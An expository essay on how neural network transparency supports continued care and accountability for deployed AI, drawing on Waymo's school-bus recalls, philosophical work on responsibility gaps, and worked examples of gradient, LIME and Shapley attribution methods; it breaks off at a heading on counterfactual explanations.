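# Transparency of Neural Networks as a Means of Continued Care for Deployed AI Systems

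## What it means to care for an AI system, and why its decisions are hard to see

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers set by an automatic training process. Such networks drive taxis, read medical scans and answer questions in chat services. The companies that run them have to keep correcting them after release, often without knowing why a network gave the output it did. Transparency researchers try to find out why. Some writers on technology believe that makers owe continued care to what they build, and they see this research as a practical way to provide it.

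A fault in Waymo's driverless taxis illustrates the work involved. In the autumn of 2025, some of the cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a software release dated 20 August had changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had features to keep a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes classed the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it to clear the way. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic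 citations and no collisions.

In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had come after the repair, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the 19 violations that the Austin school district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). The regulator wants to know whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. To answer, Waymo needs to find out which step of the computation went wrong each time and whether the later failures share a cause with the earlier ones. If they do, the November repair was incomplete; otherwise,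 it may have worked and a second fault remains.

### Care and accountability

Caring for an AI system means that the people responsible for it continue to notice problems, answer for them and fix them while it is in use. The welfare of AI systems, if they have any, is a separate question.

Companies accept at least part of this. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rejects what it calls "develop and go" and describes a cycle in which an automated critic flags poor driving, the company retrains its models, and the models go through simulation and a safety review before the next release. Waymo has an interest in describing itself this way, but the recall filing supports some of this account, since the company's own monitoring picked up the first known school bus event. A systematic review by Wieringa, which *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation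 of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) summarises, similarly concludes that each phase of a system's life cycle needs its own accountability arrangements, so approval before launch does not cover what happens afterwards.

In this literature, "answering for" a problem means being accountable for it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. In the school bus case, Waymo is the actor, the regulator is the forum, the recall filing is the account, and the inquiry of November 2026 is the questioning. Courts and auditors can also serve as forums, and *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) counts deployers and users among the possible actors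 alongside developers.

*Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that users increasingly treat humanlike systems as accountable persons, although people, not the software, must answer for a system's design, use and outcomes.

Bovens also argues that transparency alone is not accountability. An organisation can publish a great deal when no particular body has to examine it and the organisation risks nothing if the material looks bad. But accountability often requires transparency. Waymo's account rests on a claim about what happened inside its software, and a regulator can hardly judge that claim unless somebody can check it.

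### How a network turns an input into an output

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system made largely of networks. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), another interprets unusual scenes, and a third uses the results to predict what other road users will do and propose a path for the car. The parts exchange some readable data, such as lists of objects, and "learned embeddings", lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer assigned. The recall filing does not describe the prediction method that changed in August 2025, but prediction is the kind of step a network performs in this design.

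A network receives its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative sum with zero. The next layer takes these results as input, and the last layer gives the output. The numbers computed inside the network as it processes an input are called activations. They differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay fixed as long as the network is in use. The whole computation from input to output is the decision process.

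An invented network with two inner units is small enough to follow by hand. The input x₁ is 1 if a bus ahead has its red lights flashing and 0 if not. The input x₂ is 1 if the car seems to be in a priority vehicle's way. The inner units compute

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁),

and the output is a score, 1.5h₁ − h₂. The car waits if the score is above zero and otherwise drives on. Suppose that an update then lowers the weight 1.5 to 0.8.

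| Situation | h₁ | h₂ | Score before update | Score after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights flashing, nobody held up | 2 | 0 | 3 (waits) | 1.6 (waits) |
| Lights flashing, priority vehicle held up | 1 | 1 | 0.5 (waits) | −0.2 (drives on) |
| No lights, priority vehicle held up | 0 | 2 | −2 (drives on) | −2 (drives on) |

Changing one weight reverses the decision in the middle row but not in the other two. A tester who tried only those two rows would see no difference between the versions.

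Language models run on the same principle, with text as the input. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, and the attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 runs, and a language model's "decision" may be spread across many of them.

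### Why access to the weights is not enough

In each of a very large number of training steps, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

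Anyone with the file of weights can read every number in it and recompute every activation. That is enough to understand the invented network above, which has only two inner units and labelled inputs. A large network has billions of weights, and its inner units have no labels. Early researchers hoped that each unit (neuron) would stand for one recognisable thing, but they found, as Sharkey and colleagues recount, that many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several different kinds of input. An engineer can see that such a neuron is highly active but cannot tell from this which of its meanings applies.

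How a person would do a task is also a poor guide to how a network does it. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognised elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. They also cite a small network, built like a language model, that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network in effect treated each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles with trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. The researchers had every weight from the start but understood the method only in retrospect.

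Interpretability is the research and methods aimed at understanding what a trained network computes. Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision process when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This demanding standard suits care, because whoever repairs a system has to predict how it will behave in new situations.

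### Four things called transparency

Transparency is the degree to which people can learn how a system reaches its outputs. There are several kinds, and a company may provide a lot of one and none of another.

Some transparency consists of disclosing who built the system, what they trained it on, how they tested it and who approves a release. The recall filing contains a little of this information. A Field Safety Committee at Waymo decided on the software fix, and a separate Safety Board decided on the recall. A regulator can learn from such facts whom to question, but not why a car moved off.

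Records of inputs and outputs can help explain a system's failures. On 12 January 2026, two months after the repair, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the NTSB, the US body that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A human mistake was part of the cause, and examining the network's weights would not have revealed it. *Accountability Capture* (2025) observes that any form of record-keeping can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum, as these records did. The published record does not show how the software itself had classified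 the bus's signals before it sent the prompt.

An explanation of one decision gives the reasons inside the system why a particular input led to a particular output. Waymo's statement that its cars moved off because the software classed them as obstructions is an explanation of this type. An account of the general mechanism would also describe how the network predicts the intentions of buses across all the situations it may meet, including those where it predicts wrongly. Sharkey and colleagues trace the two aims to separate strands of research, one on why a model made a particular decision and the other on how it solves a whole class of problems. Engineers can often patch the software after an incident using an explanation of that incident. To know whether the patch will work at an untested bus stop, they need to understand at least part of the general mechanism or do a great deal of testing.

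Another recall shows that an explanation can leave the cause of a failure unclear. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, one in weighing hazards and one in perception. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the root causes, and its update then addressed both. Repairing both is prudent, but an outside reader cannot tell from the filing which fault sent which car into the lanes.

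Waymo also works around the problem. The company concedes in its 2026 post that decisions are hard to understand in a pure "end-to-end" network, which turns pixels directly into steering commands. It therefore runs a separate safety layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check can stop a bad plan without anyone knowing why the network proposed it, but engineers cannot learn from it what to repair.

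### Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation of a model's output can be convincing but wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the computation behind the output. They give the example of a text generator that runs alongside a model and is trained on human-written explanations. It will produce good, human-sounding reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the model computed. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it can have legal consequences. It could also lead an engineer to repair the wrong part of the system.

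Common ways of grading explanations do not always catch those that misrepresent how a model reached its decision. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which people highlight the words that justify a label, and an explanation can score well by picking out the same words. A high score shows that the explanation agrees with the human readers, but the model may have relied on something else. An explanation's plausibility to people and its faithfulness to the model's reasoning may well rise together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them on two sets of language tasks, but urges caution because the sample was small. Even a strong correlation across many explanations would not show that the one an investigator is examining is faithful.

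Checking faithfulness requires evidence from inside the network, and much of that evidence is only correlational, meaning that some activation is high whenever some property is present. The invented network shows why this can mislead. In the middle row of the table after the update, the car drives on although the lights are flashing. The activation h₁ is above zero whenever the lights flash and zero otherwise, so an observer could read the state of the lights from it and might wrongly conclude that the network was taking proper account of them.

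Researchers get causal evidence by changing an internal part of the network, letting the rest of the computation run and seeing whether the output changes. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the score from −0.2 to −1, and the car drives on as before. Setting h₂ to zero raises the score to 0.8, and the car waits. The decision to drive on therefore depended on h₂, the unit that responds to the held-up vehicle. In large networks, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces an activation with the value it had on a different input. They might run a network on a scene with the stop arm out and on the same scene with the arm folded, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the output moves towards that of the first.

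Interventions also need careful interpretation. Raising h₁ to 2 would also have made the car wait, with a score of 0.6, so the answer depends on which change the researcher tries. Large networks can have backup routes that take over when one part is disabled, so an unchanged output does not prove that the part was unused. A forced value may also put the network into a state that it never reaches on the road. An explanation is more credible when researchers can use it to predict correctly which changes will alter the output, and in which direction, on inputs that were not used to develop it.

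## Why transparency is proposed as a way to keep makers responsible

In Mary Shelley's novel *Frankenstein* (1818), a young scientist brings a creature to life, flees from it in horror and later learns that it has turned to crime. Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, argued in *Love Your Monsters* (2012) that Frankenstein's own crime was abandoning the creature. He rejected the common reading of the story as a warning against making dangerous things. He points to the scene where the two meet again on a glacier in the Alps and the creature protests that it was good until its maker left it alone. Latour treats the story as a parable about technology, in which people regret having made powerful things when they should regret having neglected them.

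The essay is mainly about environmental politics. Latour argues that the more people intervene in the world, the more they have to look after, so mastering nature does not free them from worrying about it. He considers unintended consequences a normal part of any action. He therefore reads the precautionary principle, which concerns decisions under scientific uncertainty, as a duty to follow consequences through, not as a ban on whatever nobody has proved safe. Uncertainty does not excuse delay either. In the 1980s, French authorities waited for experts to agree before acting on contaminated blood, and in the meantime hundreds of patients received transfusions carrying the AIDS virus. *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, a summary by the essay's publisher, the Breakthrough Institute, concludes that people can only make flawed technologies and so must keep improving them.

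Latour wrote little about AI. Tommaso Venturini (2023), in *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence*, found only one text, a dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. Venturini extends Latour's ideas to neural networks, observing that they succeeded by trading transparency for efficacy and that they always depend on the people who supply their data, correct their answers and keep them running. Gizem Karaali, in *Can ChatGPT be a lovable monster?*, applies Latour's parable to a chatbot. Law professor Dov Greenbaum and biomedical informatics professor Mark Gerstein draw the same lesson from Shelley's novel in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* (2025), without mentioning Latour. Philosophers who ask when people are responsible for what a machine does go further, from looking after an AI system to understanding its decisions.

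### The responsibility gap

People ordinarily hold a machine's operator responsible if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it does not. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines do not fit this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. An executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since the sale and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that day. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that nobody had enough control in this case. He calls this the responsibility gap. He argues that society must either accept the gap or stop using such machines, and he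 considers stopping unrealistic.

Nobody can control the lift because it keeps learning in use and nobody can read what it has learned. Matthias contrasts neural networks with older "symbolic" programs, whose rules an engineer can inspect and correct. Engineers can feed test patterns into a neural network and watch the output, but they cannot look up what information it has stored. They also cannot see what information is missing, which he thinks matters even more.

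Learning in use is less of a problem for networks whose weights stay fixed after release, such as those described earlier, because their makers decide when new software goes out and can test it first. For these networks, Matthias's argument rests mostly on the claim that nobody can read what the network has learned. He was too pessimistic about this, because he thought the principles on which neural networks are built made them black boxes. Researchers have since worked out what some small networks learned, including the one that did clock arithmetic with angles. If engineers can do even part of this for large networks, society has an alternative to the two options Matthias allowed.

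Philosophers disagree about how serious the gap is. Cindy Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes those who doubt that it exists, those who accept it without much concern and those who find it worrying. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead. When a driverless taxi passes a school bus, its designers, the managers who approved the release and a remote assistant may all bear some responsibility. In that case people need to know who contributed what, so evidence about what happened inside the software is just as useful as it would be with a gap.

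In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into the four gaps below. They stress that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning existed. Insight into a network would help with each gap to a different degree.

| Gap | What is missing | What insight into the network could add |
|---|---|---|
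| Culpability | A person whom others can fairly blame for a harm | Evidence of whether a developer could have foreseen the fault |
| Moral accountability | The ability to explain one's decisions to others, as a doctor does to a patient | Reasons that the doctor can pass on |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | Material for an explanation, if private contractors disclose it |
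| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and motivation to fulfil it | Early warning of a risk, but no motive to act on it |

Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which requires systems to be aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities. Santoni de Sio developed this idea earlier with Jeroen van den Hoven in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which sets two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason to stop when children are crossing. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

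Tracing in this sense leads from an outcome to a person, whereas an engineer traces a fault to a step in the computation. A safety manager who knows from long testing how often a car misjudges school buses, and accepts having to answer for those errors, could meet the tracing condition without knowing which activations produce them. Meeting it would be harder if the car did something that testing gave no reason to expect. Meaningful human control therefore requires insight into a network mainly where tests don't reliably show what the system can do.

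### The argument in steps

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, links opaque networks to responsibility in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019). He starts from Aristotle, for whom people are responsible for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. Among the things Aristotle says people may be ignorant of is the instrument they are using. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a judge who in a sense does not know what she is doing, because she relies on software to estimate whether someone will reoffend and does not know how it arrived at the estimate.

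Coeckelbergh's other reason for wanting explanations is that the person whom the judge sentences can fairly ask why. He assumes that only human beings can be responsible, so the judge, rather than the software, owes that person an answer. The purpose of a technical explanation is to help her give it, which limits how much transparency she needs. People rarely expect a complete causal history from one another, and a system is transparent enough if its users can tell those affected what they want and need to know.

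Together these writers supply the parts of an argument with five premises:

1. Those who make or run an AI system must go on caring for it after release.
2. Caring for it requires noticing its faults, tracing them to their causes and repairing them.
3. Each of these tasks requires knowledge of why the system acted as it did.
4. Neural networks are opaque, so even their makers usually lack this knowledge.
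5. Methods that make networks more transparent can supply some of it.

If all five are true, transparency helps to sustain care, though it may not be indispensable. This conclusion also assumes that the knowledge reaches somebody who is able and willing to act on it.

### Whom the care is for

Premise 1 leaves open whether the care is ultimately for the system or for the people it affects, and the two can conflict. Lucy Suchman, who studies relations between people and machines, welcomes the turn to care in *Frankenstein's Problem* (2018) but warns that it is ambivalent. She holds that nobody can control the life of a technology, but that people are still implicated in what becomes of it, so she recommends continued engagement instead of control. By this standard, a company cannot disown its model's behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted it.

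For Suchman, though, a relationship with a technology is necessary but not sufficient, and engagement can take the form of opposition. She discusses Project Maven, a US Defense Department effort to automate the analysis of drone video. She supported the Google employees who protested against their company's part in it, because she believed that more automation would worsen an already arguably illegal operation. An engineer who kept the Maven software accurate and in good repair would have been caring for the system, but the people the drones filmed might have been better off without it.

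Shannon Vallor and Bhargavi Ganesh, in *Artificial Intelligence and the imperative of responsibility* (2023), describe responsibility as a practice of social care in the exercise of power, which responds to other people's vulnerability to that power. They argue that responsibility gaps predate AI, drawing on steamboat engineering, consumer finance and environmental governance, where new powers outgrew the existing arrangements and people had to construct new forms of responsibility. If so, searching harder for the person at fault would not be enough to close a gap. Explanations of networks could help institutions assign responsibility, but people also have to build those institutions.

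The Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton thinks Latour's parable neglects power. In *Love Your Scapegoats*, he rewrites the plot so that Frankenstein is only an anxious assistant to the true creator, Professor Waldman, who delights in the monster and uses it to dominate others. In this version, the danger comes from the people the technology serves, and an assistant who looks after the monster only makes it more useful to them. Hamilton also fears that a relaxed view of unintended consequences will turn precaution into recklessness, since later care cannot undo deaths. Latour could reply that following consequences through sometimes means withdrawing a technology, but he gives no test in his essay for when to do so. Makers who promise to look after an AI system therefore still need to decide whether to release it.

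*Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) places the fault even earlier, in the method used to make the system. The paper is about facial recognition, which breaks a face down into measurable parts and assembles them into a proxy for a person's identity. According to the paper, such a method cannot care for what it produces, whatever the makers do afterwards. If that is right, a better view of the network's internals would not help, and the only remedy would be to stop using the network. The claim is harder to apply to a network that predicts traffic, which does not replace anyone's identity with a proxy. But premise 1 needs to be restricted to systems that people have good reason to keep using.

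Companies may also use the word "care" to make ordinary maintenance sound nobler than it is. *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (University of Oxford, 2026), a comment on AI in caregiving, warns against a quiet appropriation of this language and asks for open public discussion.

### Managing faults without knowing their causes

*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, adapts political theorist Joan Tronto's ethics of care and says that "the first step in care is noticing". Premise 3 is too strong as stated, because people can often notice a fault without knowing anything about a network's internals. For example, the Austin school district documented Waymo cars passing its buses, though it did not know how the cars predict traffic.

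Alex John London argues along related lines in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should judge AI systems mainly by how well they perform in rigorous tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Doctors were entitled to use these drugs because experience and careful studies had shown that the drugs worked. A hospital that insisted on explanations might end up with a less accurate AI system.

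Engineering offers a similar precedent. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), written for a US Senate committee, Vallor recalls that steamboat engines used to explode and kill people in ways that experts often could not predict or fully explain. The federal government still began regulating them in 1838. Its first attempts were inadequate, and a culture of marine safety matured only after decades of revision. For AI, Vallor recommends independent audits throughout a system's life, because small changes in its surroundings can radically alter its performance. She also recommends better ways for people to obtain redress.

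Greenbaum and Gerstein turn this approach into a programme modelled on drug regulation. Developers would have to document where their training data came from, keep out prohibited content and test for bias. Before release, systems for high-stakes uses such as law, medicine and finance would go through structured trials to measure their error rates. After release, companies would monitor their systems and report harm to a regulator. The regulator would require extra monitoring for a system with few errors, fixes for one with more, and withdrawal if the problems persisted. These graded requirements are meant to spare small companies some of the cost of regulation, which has let large companies dominate the drug industry.

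Greenbaum and Gerstein's leading example suits this approach well. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that AI had fabricated 21 of the 23 case citations in a brief. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists, so a regulator can count such errors without knowing anything about the model. Greenbaum and Gerstein worry about fabrications that nobody checks, which may enter the legal record and later the training data of other models.

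Testers can estimate an upper limit on a system's failure rate without a theory of how the system works. Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time it performs a certain kind of task. The chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This result applies only to the version they tested and to situations like those in the trials.

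Such a trial could miss the fault in the invented bus network from earlier. After its update, the network drove on whenever a bus had its lights flashing and a priority vehicle was held up. If this combination occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, a trial of 3,000 random encounters has about a 74% chance of never including it, and so of missing the fault. An engineer who knew that the score was 0.8h₁ − h₂ could find the fault by hand. Real networks are far harder to read, and testers can improve their odds by staging unusual situations. But they have to think of the right situations first, and knowing the mechanism can suggest which ones to try.

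The next table sets out how far the drug model goes for each task of care, including the duty to answer for faults.

| Task | What people can do from the outside | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Count errors and complaints, and compare versions or groups of users | Finding rare faults and errors that nobody recognises as errors |
| Tracing | Link a fault to a software version, a data source or a type of input | Finding the step that went wrong, or telling whether two failures share a cause |
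| Repairing | Restrict or withdraw the system, restore an older version, or retrain and test again | Knowing what to change, and whether the repair will hold in untried situations |
| Answering | Report error rates, test results and who approved the release | Giving an affected person the reason for one particular decision |

The limits of the model are clearest when a system needs repair. A regulator can order a fix and later check whether the error rate has fallen, but the engineers still have to work out what to change. They can add examples of the failure to the training data and retrain the network without learning why it failed. This may well work, but the network then needs another round of testing, because retraining also changes weights that it uses for other tasks.

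AI products also change more often than medicines. A tablet sold this year contains the same active ingredient as the tablets in the original trial. The software release that preceded Waymo's school bus incidents changed the cars' behaviour overnight, so evidence about the older version was no longer enough to predict how they would behave. A regulator could demand a full trial for every release, but this would be expensive and would delay urgent repairs. If engineers could show which parts of the computation an update had changed, they could concentrate their tests on those parts.

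Knowing how a product works does not remove the need to monitor it either. Greenbaum and Gerstein cite the arthritis drug Vioxx, which more than 80 million patients had taken, and say that surveillance after its approval revealed that it doubled the risk of heart attacks. Its developers had designed it to block one enzyme involved in pain while sparing a related one that protects the stomach. They understood a good deal about how it worked but still had to learn about the heart attacks from patient data.

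### Explanations without power, and explanations that shift blame

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford dispute the link between seeing a system and holding anyone to account. People may look inside a system without understanding what they see, and those who understand it may have no power to change it. Suchman describes an extreme case of the second problem, although her subject is control. A 2011 photograph shows President Obama and his advisers watching video from the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. They set the operation in motion, but in Suchman's reading they can now only watch it unfold.

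The objection applies more to a passenger or a patient than to a company's own engineers, who can hold back a release when they find a fault. This is why the argument needs its unstated assumption about who receives the knowledge. Ananny and Crawford still want investigators to look inside the software, but also to examine the whole system of people and machines.

Coeckelbergh's discussion of a fatal crash supports this advice. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, apparently after its software had treated her as a false alarm. Responsibility might lie with the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car or the state that allowed the tests. In other accidents, a faulty sensor may have sent bad data to software that was working correctly. Premise 4 is therefore incomplete. Missing records and long chains of contractors also hide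 the causes of failures, and a perfect reading of the network would not replace those records.

Gabriel Lima and colleagues argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) that explanations can even obstruct accountability. When a system gives reasons for its decisions, people may see it as an agent that deserves blame and overlook its developers. An explanation may also persuade people that those subject to a decision had some control over it. For example, if a bank's system tells a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the result, the applicant may blame themselves, although the bank chose the model and the threshold. Developers who want to avoid blame can exploit both effects, so Lima and colleagues favour binding regulation.

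A faithful explanation can mislead in the same way if it stops too soon. An account of the Austin incident of January 2026 that stopped at the remote assistant's wrong answer would be accurate but would place all the responsibility on the assistant. Other people had designed the prompt, and others had decided that the car should rely on the answer.

Developers can also use opacity as an excuse. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford examine how claims of "superhuman" accuracy go together with an inability to explain the results, which they describe as power without responsibility. An article on AIhub adds that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from human decisions about training, permissions and deployment. Companies can thus use either an explanation or the lack of one to deflect blame. Their success depends largely on whether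 a court or regulator can ask further questions and demand the evidence.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn supporters of explainable AI against "technical solutionism", the belief that better technology alone will solve the moral and social problem of responsibility. Engineers also need the time and incentive to act on what they find. Julian Orr, who wrote about service technicians, reads *Frankenstein* as a lesson that people must look after what they create. He found that technicians receive little recognition for keeping machines working, and that their employers often choose unsuitable tools for them. An interpretability team whose findings never reach the people who approve releases would be in a similar position.

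Transparency is therefore not enough to ensure care, and some care is possible without it. People can notice many faults and take a dangerous system out of service without looking inside it. But they need insight into the network, or very extensive testing, to judge whether two failures share a cause or whether a repair will hold in new conditions. Insight is most useful when failures are rare and severe and when the software changes too fast for full trials. For a program that recommends music, error counts and the ability to restore the previous version may be enough. All this assumes that premise 5 is true and that the available methods give engineers correct information about large networks. Only experiments on those methods can establish whether they do.

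## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

When a bank's network rejects a loan application, or a car's network misjudges a school bus, an engineer will usually want to know which parts of the input led to that output. Input attribution scores each part, such as a pixel in an image, a word in a text or an entry on a loan form, by how much it contributed. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. Input attribution is convenient because it works on a finished network without retraining, and several of the methods require only the ability to run the model.

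### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input value changed very slightly and the others stayed the same. A computer can find the gradients for all inputs in one backward pass through the network, using the same calculation as training. For an image, this gives one number per pixel, and displaying the numbers as brightness produces a saliency map.

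After the update, the invented bus network's score was 0.8h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁), where x₁ is 1 if the lights are flashing and x₂ is 1 if the car is holding up a priority vehicle. The car waited if the score was above zero. When the lights are flashing and the car is in nobody's way, the score is 1.6, and the gradient is +1.6 for x₁ and −0.8 for x₂. If a priority vehicle then arrives and is held up, the score falls to −0.2 and the car drives on. An engineer who took −0.8 as the effect of that arrival would expect the score to fall only to 0.8 and the car to go on waiting, because h₂ is inactive at the starting point and so doesn't contribute to the gradient there.

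Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input b and moving to the actual input x in small steps:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for input i along the line from b to x)

Suppose the baseline is the scene with nobody held up. The gradient for the held-up vehicle is −0.8 over the first half of the line and −2.8 over the second. The average is −1.8, and the score falls by exactly 1.8. The result accounts for the difference between the output and the baseline's output, so it depends on which baseline the engineer picks.

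### Fitting a simple model around one decision

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's output without using the inside of the model. LIME divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. It creates many variants of the input by removing pieces at random and runs the model on each one. Then it fits a weighted sum of only a few pieces to the model's outputs, giving more importance to variants that resemble the original. The explanation is the set of weights, which estimate how much each piece raises or lowers the output for inputs close to the original.

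Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any decision, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words. They also name cases where it must fail. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible, because the colour is everywhere. LIME's weighted sum is also a poor fit if the model's output changes irregularly even among inputs close to the one being explained.

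### Dividing the score with Shapley values

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the players and the model's score as the proceeds. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain i, and v(S) is the score when the model receives only the inputs in S. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when input i is added, taken over all orders in which the inputs could be added.

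Suppose someone with an income of £40,000 and debts of £20,000 applies for a loan. The bank's model scores applications from 0 to 1, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. The model cannot run with a blank field, so the program replaces an "unknown" entry with the value for a typical applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £8,000. The second column of the table gives the resulting scores.

| | Baseline: typical applicant | Baseline: typical approved borrower |
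|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing known | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Score with income only | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Score with debt only | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Score with both | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of income | +0.125 | −0.075 |
| Shapley value of debt | −0.275 | −0.375 |
| Sum | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Giving the model the income first raises the score from 0.50 to 0.70, a gain of 0.20. Giving it the income after the debt raises the score only from 0.30 to 0.35, a gain of 0.05. The income's value is the average of these gains, +0.125. The debt lowers the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.35 if it comes second, so its value is −0.275. The two values add up to −0.15, the whole change from 0.50 to 0.35.

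In the last column, the program fills the blanks with the figures of a typical approved borrower, who earns £55,000 and owes £5,000. The model, the applicant and the final score are the same as before, but income now counts against the applicant. Both results are correct, because the applicant earns more than most people who apply and less than most who are approved. The bank could truthfully list the income as a strength or as a weakness.

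Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three attractive properties at once. The values add up to the model's output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's value never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that v(S) can be defined in many ways, with very different results, which they say makes the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. Some definitions give nonzero values to inputs that the model never uses. For example, if the program estimates an unknown income from the applicant's postcode, the postcode can receive a share although the model ignores it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that it can be unclear how to choose a baseline. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 30 inputs form more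 than a billion groups. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample.

### Counterfactual explanations

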